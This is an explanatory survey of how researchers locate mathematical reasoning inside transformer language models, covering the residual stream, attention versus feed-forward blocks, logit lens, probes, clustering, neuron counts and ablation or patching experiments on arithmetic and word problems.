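# Where mathematical reasoning is located in transformer language models: attention, feed-forward blocks and depth

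## What a transformer layer contains, and what it means to locate an ability in it

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that pass the text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Such a model can work through a school word problem or a competition problem. Training produced this ability by adjusting billions of numbers at once, and nobody assigned it to a particular layer. Researchers therefore ask which layers the ability is located in, and which of a layer's two main parts, attention or the feed-forward block. The answer depends on what "located" means, because the word covers several claims that require different evidence.

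### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, numbers or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length ranges from a few hundred in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer then adds another vector to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream, and treats it as a communication channel that carries information between layers but does no processing itself.

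For one token position, the update at layer l is

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention heads, and m(l) is the output of its feed-forward block (many papers call this block the MLP, for multilayer perceptron). Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, write the update this way for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, in which both parts take the same input, h(l−1). In the more usual design, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out, attention goes first and the feed-forward block receives h(l−1) + a(l). The sum looks the same either way. The difference shows up once somebody starts removing parts: in the usual design, deleting a layer's attention output also changes what the feed-forward block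 of that layer has to work with.

After all L layers, the final vector is the token's starting vector plus every a and every m added along the way. The model compares this final vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, called the logit, which the model then converts into a probability. Since the final vector is a sum, the logit for "6" splits into one contribution per component, and much of the measurement in this field relies on that split. The split needs a caveat because real models also rescale the vector before each part uses it, and both Elhage and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues leave this normalisation out of their equations for simplicity.

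The additive design also means that whatever a component writes into the stream stays there until a later component cancels it. A number the model computes in layer 10 may still be present in layer 25, whether or not anything in between has used it.

### What attention and feed-forward blocks can do by construction

A layer's attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. For the current position, a head scores every position up to and including that one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted mix of the information at those positions. Its query and key matrices determine where it takes information from, and its value and output matrices determine what it carries over and in what form. In code, the output matrices of all the heads in a layer usually appear as a single matrix, the output projection or o_proj. Elhage and colleagues point out that this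 matrix splits into one block per head, so a(l) is the sum of what the individual heads write. A researcher can therefore study or delete one head without altering the others in that layer.

A feed-forward block never looks at another position. It multiplies the current vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result back down to the original length:

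m = W_out · σ(W_in · h)

The entries of the longer list are the block's neurons. Many recent models add a gating matrix, and some replace the single block with a collection of smaller ones. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for instance, a router picks a few of these smaller blocks, called "experts", for each token. All of these variants still process each position separately.

Elhage and colleagues discuss a limiting case that shows most clearly how much this restriction matters, a transformer with no layers. It can predict the next token only from the current one, because nothing in it moves information between positions. Adding feed-forward blocks alone would not change this. Take the prompt "How much is 25 plus 7?" The model has to produce the answer at the last position, where the vector starts as the embedding of a question mark. Only attention can bring information about the 25 and the 7 to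 that position. This follows from the architecture, so no experiment is needed to establish it.

Nearly everything else has to be determined by experiment. The architecture does not determine which layers or heads move information between positions. It also does not limit attention to moving information, since a head transforms what it moves and its attention weights depend nonlinearly on the vectors. The addition could also happen before the final position. The model has already processed "25 plus" by the time it reaches "7", so a feed-forward block at that position could in principle compute 32, and attention could then move the result to the end.

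### Relative depth, and models that complicate it

Models differ in their number of layers, so the same layer number can correspond to different relative depths. Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32. Counting from 0, their last layers are 27 and 31. Relative depth is the layer's number divided by the number of the last layer, which puts layer 21 at 21/27 = 0.78 in the Qwen model and at 21/31 = 0.68 in the Llama model. The nearest Llama counterpart of Qwen's layer 21 is layer 24. Papers that count from 1 shift every layer number by one, a difference of about 0.04 in relative depth in a 28-layer model, which is enough to matter when a claim concerns a single layer. Relative depth is a convenient way to compare models, but networks with different numbers of layers need not divide their work in proportion to depth.

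Some recent models break the tidy picture altogether. DeepSeek-V4 carries several residual streams in parallel and updates them by

X(l+1) = B·X(l) + C·F(A·X(l))

Here A combines the streams into one ordinary vector as input to the layer F, C distributes the layer's output back over the streams, and B mixes the streams with one another. Sebastian Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* gives the number of streams as four and explains that they are meant to make the pathway around the layers richer without making the layers wider.

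Attention residuals also depart from the standard design. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) contrasts them with the standard stream, in which every earlier output enters a fixed sum. With attention residuals, a layer's input is a weighted sum of the earlier outputs. In the formula in *Depth Memory* (2026), the weights are a softmax over scores between each earlier output and a query vector that the layer has learned. One component's output can then count heavily for one later layer and hardly at all for the next, so the component no longer has a single, fixed contribution to the stream. A less resource-intensive version groups layers into blocks and weights the blocks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in autumn 2026, uses eight blocks, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

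A layer's relative depth is ambiguous in looped models, which run some layers more than once per token. GLM-5.4, another November 2026 entry in the gallery, runs layers 27 to 54 twice for every token, so its 78 distinct layers yield 106 layer applications. Layer 27 is about a third of the way through the list of layers, but in execution order it runs a quarter of the way through and again just past the middle. Other models replace most attention layers with other types of layer that also move information between positions. One small model in the gallery has 29 Mamba-3 layers and only 7 attention layers. In such models, both types of layer move information between positions, and no other component does.

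Research on mathematical ability mostly uses older, plainer designs. Stolfo and colleagues study GPT-J, Pythia and the first LLaMA, and later studies often use Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The simple equation describes these models well, but a location found in one of them may have no counterpart in a looped model.

### The skills inside one word problem

Mathematical reasoning involves several skills, and different parts of a network might serve different ones. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In one problem, which requires several of these skills, Beth bakes 4 batches of 2 dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver must find how many each person gets.

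The model has to pick out the quantities 4, 2 and 16, and convert "dozen" to 12. It has to work out that the batches call for multiplication and the sharing calls for division. It then has to calculate 4 × 2 = 8, 8 × 12 = 96 and 96 ÷ 16 = 6. It must also keep track of which step it is on, so that it divides 96 rather than 8 and stops at 6.

You can't tell from a wrong final answer which of these went wrong. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests two of the skills separately. One is abstract formulation, which means translating a story into a mathematical expression, and the other is arithmetic computation, which means evaluating that expression. For the problem about Beth's cookies, the model would have four tasks. It would solve the original problem, evaluate the expression 4 × 2 × 12 ÷ 16, write that expression from the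 story without evaluating it, and write x × y × 12 ÷ z from a version of the story with letters in place of numbers. A layer that matters for evaluating the numerical expression may not matter for writing the one with letters.

The ability to keep track of steps is complicated to locate because models usually write their steps out. In a chain of thought, the model produces its solution one token at a time, and every token passes through the same layers. Layer 20 runs on the word "Beth", again on the first multiplication sign, and again just before the final 6. A location is therefore a place in the network, so finding that the late layers do the calculating doesn't mean that the calculating happens late in the written answer.

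Writing out intermediate steps also changes what the layers have to do. Within one pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so layer 5 cannot use anything computed in layer 25. Once the model has written "8", however, that token enters the first layer as input, and every layer can use it at the positions that follow. A model that must answer at once has to solve all of Beth's problem in one pass, whereas written steps let it do much less in each pass and keep some intermediate results in the text. Results from one setting therefore may not hold in the other.

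### The usual tests, and the stages of training

For the single-pass setting, researchers mostly use bare calculations. Stolfo and colleagues write prompts such as "How much is n1 plus n2?" from six templates for each of the four basic operations. They keep the numbers between 1 and 300 because the models split larger ones into several tokens. They also put two worked examples before each question. The answer then appears as one token at a known position, which makes it easy to track. They pair prompts that differ only in the numbers, or only in the operation, so that any difference inside the model has a known cause. Cheng and colleagues use slightly more ordinary language, in 3,600 word problems of one or two steps built from 1,200 templates.

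GSM8K is the standard test for longer solutions. It has about 8,500 problems, including 1,000 in the test set, and each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. People wrote the problems individually to avoid the sameness of templates, and Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent contain a serious error.

MATH-500 is a harder set of 500 problems from the MATH dataset, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). The full dataset has 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues needed more training problems for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), so they took 4,500 from the MATH test set and kept the remaining 500, chosen uniformly at random, for evaluation. The 500 have the same mix of subjects and difficulties as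 the full test set. GSM8K and MATH-500 are now too easy for the strongest models, but not for the small open models whose internals researchers can examine.

Both tests normally count only the final answer. Lightman and colleagues note that this gives credit to solutions that reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Scoring only the final answer also makes it harder to locate an ability. If altering a layer lowers accuracy on GSM8K, the score alone does not show whether the model can no longer multiply or can no longer keep track of the steps in its solution.

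How a model was trained also matters. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, more than 32 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V4. Post-training then adapts this base model, and can include fine-tuning on worked solutions or instructions, reinforcement learning that rewards good answers, and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. DeepSeek used all three, training separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields and then merging their abilities into one model.

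Post-training can greatly raise mathematical scores, but the higher scores don't show whether it builds new mechanisms or makes better use of those the base model already had. To investigate this, *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compares base, instruction-tuned, distilled and reinforcement-learning versions of both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Versions within a family share one architecture, so layer 12 of one corresponds to layer 12 of another.

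### Three things that "located" can mean

Suppose the model has written "12 × 8 =" in Beth's problem and is about to produce 96, and a researcher claims that the multiplication happens in layer 20.

The claim might mean that a simple classifier, or a comparison with the vocabulary, can recover the product, 96, from the vector after layer 20. This shows that the information is present at that point. But the stream preserves what earlier layers wrote, so one of them may have put it there, and later layers may not use it.

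Locating an ability in a layer might also mean that the model needs that layer for it. To test this, a researcher deletes the layer's output and checks whether the model still writes 96. If it doesn't, the model seems to depend on the layer, but perhaps not for multiplication, because a model that can no longer produce sensible English will also fail at arithmetic. To control for this, Nepal and colleagues repeat their deletions on trivia questions, and Stolfo and colleagues compare arithmetic with factual questions and with fetching a number from the prompt. If the model does still write 96, layer 20 may have taken part in the calculation anyway, with other layers compensating for the deletion.

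In the remaining sense, an ability is located where a researcher can control the model's answer. For example, the researcher replaces the vector at layer 20 with one from a problem whose product is 60, or pushes it in a chosen direction, and the model writes 60. This shows that something there affects the answer, though possibly by a route the model does not ordinarily use.

Each of these tests is easy to pass on its own. The answer can always be read at the top of the network, because the model is about to output it. Overwriting the final vector always changes the output, but that doesn't show that the last layer does the multiplication. The question's starting vectors are needed, because without them the model has no question to answer. A claim about location is interesting when it passes more than one kind of test and specifies a unit (a whole layer, one head, a set of weights) and a position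 in the text. Stolfo and colleagues intervene on one layer at one token, while Nepal and colleagues switch a layer off for the entire solution, so "layer 20 matters" would mean something different in each study.

Locating mathematical reasoning means testing how much the layers and heads where quantities and results can be read overlap with those the model needs to answer correctly, and whether intervening on them changes the answer predictably. It also means testing whether a location found for a single sum also applies to a solution with many written steps, and to the same model after post-training.

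## Reading what each layer holds as a problem is solved

The least invasive way to look for mathematical reasoning is to record a model's internal vectors as it works on a problem, without changing them. Researchers can then look for the layer where the answer first becomes readable, the components that push the output towards it, or the layers with the strongest activity. A layer can score high on one of these measures and low on another, so interpreting a result requires knowing what the method computes.

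### Reading an intermediate vector as a prediction

A model normally compares only its last vector with the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, makes the same comparison after every layer. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026),

logits(l) = W_U · h(l)

where W_U is the matrix of stored token vectors. In practice the model's final normalisation usually comes first. Suppose the model has written "12 × 8 =". A high logit for "96" at layer 20 means that the model would probably answer 96 if it skipped all the later layers. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) applies the lens to arithmetic in this way, with one reading after each layer's attention and another after its feed-forward block.

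The lens assumes that intermediate vectors already have the format the output step requires, but in early layers they mostly don't. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the lens's top choices in early layers came mostly from outside the thousand most frequent tokens. Picking tokens at random would give much the same result, because nearly the whole vocabulary lies outside that thousand. The tuned lens tries to fix the format mismatch by training a separate affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) for each layer, so that the reading comes as close as possible to the model's final output (*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, 2026). With the tuned lens, frequent tokens dominate the top choices in early layers instead. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tested whether this was just a bias from training the maps and concluded that it was not. Still, a map trained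 to match the final output has some freedom to anticipate what later layers will do, so its readings may not show what the current layer has already done.

A missing answer is also hard to interpret. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025), the intermediate result of a calculation was the top token in 2,799 of 4,401 prompts, or 63.6 percent. In the remaining prompts, the model may never have computed it, or may have held it in a form that doesn't line up with the output vocabulary. Some information a calculation needs, such as whether a column produces a carry, has no obvious token. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that a token that ranks first at layer 10 may be gone by the end because later layers overwrite it.

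*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* describes earlier work that found four phases in several model families: the model assembles words from tokens, builds up features, gathers these into candidate next tokens, and finally suppresses what is irrelevant. On that account, candidates for the next token emerge fairly late in ordinary text as well, so the late appearance of an answer is not specific to mathematics.

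### Splitting a logit among components

Direct logit attribution, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, multiplies a single component's output by the unembedding matrix, while the logit lens applies the same matrix to the running total of outputs. Ignoring normalisation, the lens reading after layer 20 therefore equals the reading after layer 19 plus the attributions of layer 20's heads and its feed-forward block.

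A large positive attribution for "96" means that the component directly raises that token's score. This doesn't necessarily make "96" more likely, since raising every token's score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers often attribute the difference between two logits instead. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) does this for small two-layer transformers that distinguish elliptic curves of rank 0 from those of rank 1 (the rank measures how plentiful a curve's rational solutions are). Across 50 such models, the second layer's feed-forward block had an average absolute contribution 3.2 times that of the first layer's feed-forward block and 7.5 times that of an individual head. All the heads together accounted for less than 15 percent of the variance in the logit.

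Direct attribution counts only what a component sends straight to the output, so it can understate the importance of the heads. A head that fetches 12 and 8 gets almost no credit for 96, even if the feed-forward block that writes 96 could not have done so without it. The method also favours late components, because early ones affect the output more through other components. A dominant last block is therefore roughly what one would expect in a two-layer model.

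Attribution is also a poor guide to what the model would lose by removing a component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows that the final normalisation alone can make up part of the loss. Removing a head's output can leave a shorter vector, which the normalisation then scales up, amplifying the remaining support for the answer. Other heads can also compensate. *Copy Suppression* (2023) removed three heads that copy a name to the output of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. This changed the direct contributions of all the downstream heads, and some that had contributed little before now supported the right name.

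### Training a probe to find a quantity

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on recorded vectors and then tests on new ones. The commonest kind is linear:

p(y | h) = softmax(W·h + b)

Here y is the quantity the probe predicts, and W and b are the parameters it learns. Unlike the logit lens, a probe can be trained to detect anything the researcher can label. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses probes to test for the intermediate variables of column addition after each of a model's 32 layers. It trains a separate probe for each combination of model version, variable, column, kind of token position and layer, using 64 training problems and 64 test problems for each number length (two, four and six digits).

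High accuracy means that a linear boundary can recover the variable. The paper adds that this does not show that the model uses that boundary to produce its answer. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which also trains one probe per layer for variables such as carries and result digits, draws a stronger conclusion. It takes accuracy at or near 100 percent as evidence of a "clear and stable representation" in that layer, and treats the order in which variables become readable as the order in which the model processes them. The second inference is weaker than the first, because a carry could be present from an early layer in a form that no linear probe detects and become linearly readable only much later.

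Whether a probe finds the result can depend on the type of probe. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) looks for the correct result at the equals sign, including in worked solutions to word problems. Its linear probe did poorly. On the worked solutions, logistic probes, circular probes (which treat digits as angles) and small neural networks recovered the result with 80 to 90 percent accuracy in the best layers, levelling off over the last three or four layers. Using only the linear probe might have led to the conclusion that the result wasn't there. A flexible probe, however, may find a result that the model hasn't computed. If the vector holds 12 and 8 separately, a small neural network may learn to multiply them, and its accuracy then reflects the probe's own arithmetic.

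Probes can also memorise labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard check, which is to assign random labels to words and train the same probe on those. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence of what the layer holds.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports experiments in which probes fitted by ordinary least squares predicted a number well from the activations, but found directions that failed when used to intervene on the network. Along one independent axis of the activations, such a probe has a weight of c/v, where c is the axis's covariance with the target and v is its variance. Sampling noise gives even an unused axis a small covariance, and if the variance is much smaller still, the weight is large. For example, an axis that the network uses, with c = 0.8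 and v = 1, gets a weight of 0.8, while an unused axis with c = 0.001 and v = 0.0001 gets a weight of 10, so the probe points mostly along the unused axis. Ridge regression replaces v with v + λ, and with λ = 0.1 the weights become about 0.73 and 0.01. In the paper's experiments, the directions from ridge regression lay close to those from a method that searches for directions by intervening on the network. In a toy transformer, the ordinary least-squares directions failed even with exhaustive data.

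### How tokens regroup with depth

Clustering requires no label and no target token. Nepal and colleagues use it to measure how far each layer has reorganised a text. They run one prompt through the model, sort the token vectors from layer 0 (the output of the first transformer layer) into K clusters, and do the same separately at every later layer. They then compare each later clustering D with the original clustering C by normalised mutual information:

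NMI(C, D) = I(C, D) / ((H(C) + H(D)) / 2)

H is the entropy of a clustering, which is higher when tokens spread evenly over many clusters. I is the information that a token's cluster in one grouping gives about its cluster in the other. For example, layer 0 might sort four tokens, 4, 2, × and ÷, into numbers and operators. If a later layer keeps those two groups, the NMI is 1. If it puts 4 with × and 2 with ÷, knowing a token's old group doesn't help predict its new one, and the NMI is 0.

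The score starts high on mathematics and drops sharply around layers 20 to 25 in Qwen-2.5-7B and layers 13 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B, but stays nearly flat on trivia. The base and post-trained versions of each model have similar curves. Nepal and colleagues conjecture that each early cluster holds tokens of one kind, such as numbers or operators, and that the score drops when the model starts to relate tokens of different kinds. The layers whose removal most harms mathematical performance in their experiments (23 in Qwen, 15 and 18 in Llama) fall within the ranges where the score drops.

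The coincidence is suggestive, but each range covers about a fifth of the network, so a match could fairly easily occur by chance. The ranges also don't overlap in relative depth, with Qwen's running from 0.74 to 0.93 and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.58. If the drop marks a stage of mathematical reasoning, that stage occurs at quite different depths in the two models.

The prompts are a bigger worry. Nepal and colleagues used only one per task. The mathematical prompt contains 14 MATH-500 problems with their solutions, two from each subject, and the trivia prompt contains 20 question-answer pairs. The model reads the solutions in a single pass and never has to produce one. Because the 14 problems are unrelated, a layer that grouped tokens by problem would also lower the NMI, without any reasoning. Nepal and colleagues chose this format partly because it encourages the model to keep the problems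 separate. They call the analysis exploratory and acknowledge that the results may be specific to this prompt.

The trivia comparison is inconclusive because the texts differ in more than subject. Nepal and colleagues suggest that trivia has fewer kinds of token to mix. Twenty short answers also probably make a shorter text than 14 worked solutions, and unadjusted NMI tends to be higher when fewer tokens are divided among a fixed number of clusters. Nepal and colleagues used 50 clusters and found similar trends with anything from 10 to 70, so the difference in length is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A better test would use many separate problems, match them with non-mathematical texts of similar length and variety, and follow the clusters while the model writes its own solution.

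### Counting and measuring feed-forward neurons

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, also measure activity inside the feed-forward blocks directly. They count the neurons with activation above zero across all layers, then average this total over the generated tokens. They did this for six models and nine datasets, with both chain-of-thought and standard prompts.

On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, Llama-3.1-70B averaged about 820,000 active neurons with the standard prompt and 790,000 with the chain of thought, out of about 2.3 million. The largest differences between the two conditions were consistently in the last third of the layers, but their direction depended on the task. Writing out the steps reduced the number of active neurons in the final layers on GSM8K, but increased it in the later layers on AQuA and on questions about coin flips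 and sports. The pattern seems to follow the answer format more than the subject, since GSM8K and AQuA are both mathematical but only AQuA has a fixed set of possible answers, as the coin-flip and sports questions do.

Yang and colleagues propose that written steps narrow the search when the answer is open-ended, and make the model weigh every option when the options are fixed. But the difference in activation may simply reflect the text being averaged, since a standard prompt leads to a few answer tokens while a chain of thought contains dozens of ordinary words. The count of active neurons is also crude. It treats a neuron barely above zero the same as a very active one, and in blocks with a gating matrix it misses neurons with negative outputs, which can also change the residual stream.

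In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded the feed-forward neurons of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at the last token of questions from the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The mean absolute activation was low in the early layers, rose through the middle and was highest in the deep layers. The pattern was much the same for every subject, including mathematics and law, with noticeable differences only in some of the deeper layers. If only the mathematics curve were plotted, the rise could easily be mistaken for a late stage specific to mathematics.

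The architecture leads us to expect some growth of this kind. The residual stream tends to get longer as layers add to it, and each part reads a rescaled version, so a late layer has to write more to shift the stream by the same proportion. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) tracked the largest entries in the stream and found that in Qwen2.5 they jump in the early or middle layers and then stay high, while in Qwen3.5 and Gemma they build up gradually. The peak did not fall at the same relative depth in every model. Comparisons between individual neurons need a similar correction, since some are always more active than others. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts each neuron's mean over all samples and divides by its standard deviation.

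Which neurons are active is more informative than the average size of their activations. Pan and colleagues took the 500 most active neurons in a layer for each subject and measured the overlap between subjects. At layer 5 of 36, nearly all subjects shared most of these neurons. By layer 15, related subjects shared more of them than unrelated ones did, and this separation was clearest at layer 25. At layer 35 the overlap increased again. The intermediate layers therefore have a subject-specific pattern that the average does not show, though it could equally reflect a subject's vocabulary or the reasoning it requires.

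### Composition and preservation among attention heads

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, also start by measuring the size of each head's output, but study how these sizes vary together over time. They record the length of each head's output vector at every token Qwen3-8B-Base generates as it writes solutions to GSM8K problems. This gives one sequence of numbers per head for each solution, and they standardise each sequence to remove its scale.

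They then take the heads two at a time and ask how well the pair's current values predict its next ones. A technique from information theory, integrated information decomposition, divides this predictive information into parts. Some of it is redundant, meaning that either head alone would supply it. Some is synergistic, meaning that only the two together supply it. Two coin tosses illustrate synergy: if you want to know whether the coins match, seeing one of them tells you nothing and seeing both settles it. A pair's preservation score is the information that is redundant at one step and still redundant at the next. Its composition score is the information that is synergistic at both steps. A head's scores are averages over its pairings with all other heads, and its orientation is

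S_orient = S_comp − S_pres

In Qwen3-8B-Base, heads with a positive orientation cluster in the middle layers, and heads with a negative one are more common near the first and last layers. Consistent with this, the outer layers' updates tend to add to directions already in the residual stream, while the middle layers' updates are at right angles to those directions or partly against them. Zhang, Shen and colleagues conclude that the outer layers mainly preserve and route information and the middle layers transform it.

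The measurement does not fully support the labels. The length of a head's output does not show whether the head moved a 4, the word "dozen" or a comma. The output lengths of two heads can jointly predict their next output lengths even if the heads are not combining any facts about the problem.

When Zhang, Shen and colleagues apply the same analysis to whole layers and count only the feed-forward output, the sharp middle region disappears. Instead, preservation is stronger in the early layers, and composition grows gradually towards the later intermediate layers. Adding the attention output brings back a distinct band, in the middle layers or somewhat beyond. They suggest that attention selects what the feed-forward blocks then transform. That is plausible, but the result also means that the layers where composition appears to happen depend partly on which outputs are counted.

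Their tests of what the middle layers contain are more convincing, because they use whole vectors. The first estimates intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary locally. For each vector it compares r_k, the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, with the distances r_j to the nearer ones:

d = [average of log(r_k / r_j)]^(−1)

In a high-dimensional cloud most neighbours are almost as far away as the k-th, so the logarithms are small and d is large. The estimate of d decreases in the middle layers, so the vectors there lie on a lower-dimensional surface. The estimate comes from 50 GSM8K problems with at most 30 generated tokens each, so it covers little more than the opening of a typical solution.

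Compactness alone could mean many things, so they also tested for abstract rules with two vocabularies that share no words. The rule ABBA might appear as "cat dog dog cat" in one and "oil pig pig oil" in the other. They measured whether sequences that follow the same rule have similar relations to one another in both vocabularies, and found that this alignment rises in the middle layers. Sequence length might account for part of the rise, since the sequences had three or four words depending on the rule. They excluded this explanation in a second test, which used six rules of equal length. They trained a linear probe to identify the rule from sequences in one vocabulary and tested it on the other. They gave the probe only what each layer adds to the residual stream, so that no layer is credited with information an earlier one wrote. The probe's accuracy rises over a similar range of layers,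 while another probe becomes less accurate at identifying the word the model has just read.

This is good evidence that the middle layers represent patterns in a way that doesn't depend on particular words. This may not be the ability that solves Beth's cookie problem, since recognising ABBA requires no quantities or arithmetic. The basis for linking it to mathematics is that the two kinds of result appear at similar depths.

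Zhang, Shen and colleagues repeated the analyses on Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-14B-Base, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B-IT. The composing heads sit somewhat earlier in the smallest Qwen model and spread over a wider range in the largest. In Llama they alternate with preserving heads across the intermediate layers, and in Gemma the pattern is broad and noisy. Across all five models, the results support only the weaker claim that composition is concentrated away from the outermost layers.

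They also intervened. In one experiment they skipped a layer throughout the solution, and in another they skipped it only while the model processed the prompt. In two more they subtracted what the layer had written from the input of a single later layer, at all positions or only at generated ones. Each time they measured the relative change in what a later layer writes:

D(s, l) = ‖C(l) − C′(l)‖ / ‖C(l)‖

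C(l) is the normal contribution of layer l, and C′(l) is its contribution after the intervention on layer s. Skipping interior layers caused the largest disturbances, and skipping them only during the prompt still affected the text generated afterward. A high D shows that later layers respond to the change, but not whether the answer got worse.

They removed heads cumulatively, leaving the first and last layers intact, and measured accuracy on GSM8K. In Gemma3-12B-IT, accuracy fell most when they removed the most composition-oriented heads first, less when they removed heads at random, and least when they started with the preserving heads. In the other models, removing composing heads first lowered accuracy more than removing preserving heads first, and usually more than removing heads at random. The paper also mentions a performance crash of up to 400 percent, which cannot refer to accuracy,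 since accuracy can fall by at most 100 percent.

The ordering gives the composition score some practical meaning, but it doesn't mean that every head in the middle of the network is indispensable. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) masked single heads and measured how much worse the model became at predicting tokens. In Llama-3, the heads that mattered most were in layers 11 to 14 and at the two ends of the network (layers 0 to 2 and 30 to 31). Masking a single head in layers 15 to 27 usually had almost no effect. The two studies can both be right, because Zhang, Shen and colleagues left the outermost layers out of their comparison, and a network can often compensate for losing one head but not for losing many.

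### Why a readable signal may go unused

A later component reads the residual stream by multiplying it by its own matrix. If this matrix maps a direction to zero, the component cannot respond to information in that direction, even if a probe can easily decode it. The stream also keeps results that no later component uses.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which a model must report the right value from among competing candidates. The paper trained a probe on the final layer using only trials where the model chose a wrong candidate. In one setting, the probe still found the correct value 73.9 percent of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance, so the final layer often held the correct value even though the model reported a wrong one.

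Even when a probe and the model use related information, they may use different parts of it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the activations into features and ranked them by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and separately by their influence on the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27 percent of outputs, compared with 6 percent for an equal number that ranked high only on the match with the probe and 1 percent for random features.

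The opposite mismatch can also occur. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, the vectors at the objects' positions influenced the model's count, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the vectors at those positions, but changing them no longer affected the answer. Choosing layers by probe accuracy would therefore have missed the ones where these vectors influenced the count.

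## Testing a location by changing the network

Researchers may be able to read a result from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. They therefore test whether the model depends on a component's output by changing that output while the model runs and observing the effect on its answer. Their techniques differ mainly in what they replace the output with.

### Taking a component's output away

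Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. For example, a researcher runs the model on "12 × 8 =", zeroes the output of one attention head, and lets the later layers run on the altered stream. The researcher then measures the damage as the drop in the logit or probability of "96", or in accuracy over many problems. Skipping a layer means zeroing both its attention output a(l) and its feed-forward output m(l), so h(l) = h(l−1) and the next layer receives the previous layer's stream unchanged.

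Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts, so the result depends on which prompts are used. Suppose a head writes the same large vector on every multiplication problem, plus a small part that depends on the numbers. Zero ablation removes both. Mean ablation over multiplication problems keeps the large vector, so it tests only whether the model needs the small part. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on another prompt, and researchers usually average the effect over several such prompts.

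These methods can support the claim that the model needs a component, but they don't show what it needs the component for.

### Putting in an output from another problem

Activation patching replaces a component's output with one recorded from a run with a different answer. *PatchLens* describes a version with two prompts and three runs. The researcher first runs "12 × 5 =" and records, for example, the output of layer 20's feed-forward block at the equals sign, then runs "12 × 8 =" normally for comparison. In the third run, the researcher repeats "12 × 8 =" but replaces the block's output with the recorded one. If "60" becomes more likely and "96" less likely, the block's output carries information that distinguishes the two problems, and later layers respond to it.

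Patching can test whether a component is needed or whether acting on it is enough to change the answer, depending on the direction. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, matches the first with "noising", which puts an output from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean one. It matches the second with "denoising", which does the reverse. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two measure different quantities. Let Y be a score for the right answer, a the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted one, and Y(a, M(a′)) the score on the clean prompt when component M has its output from the corrupted one. Then

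noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

The drop in score from corrupting a component in the clean run (noising), minus the gain from restoring it in the corrupted run, is called the interaction. It measures how far the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. For example, a model might score 1 for "96" only if one head fetches the 12 and another fetches the 8, and the corrupted prompt might contain neither number. Corrupting one head in the clean run lowers the score by 1. Restoring it in the corrupted run leaves the score at 0 because the other number is still missing, so the interaction is +1. If either head could instead supply the finished product alone, corrupting one would not change the score and restoring one would raise it by 1, for an interaction of −1. A researcher who used only noising would find these two heads unimportant.

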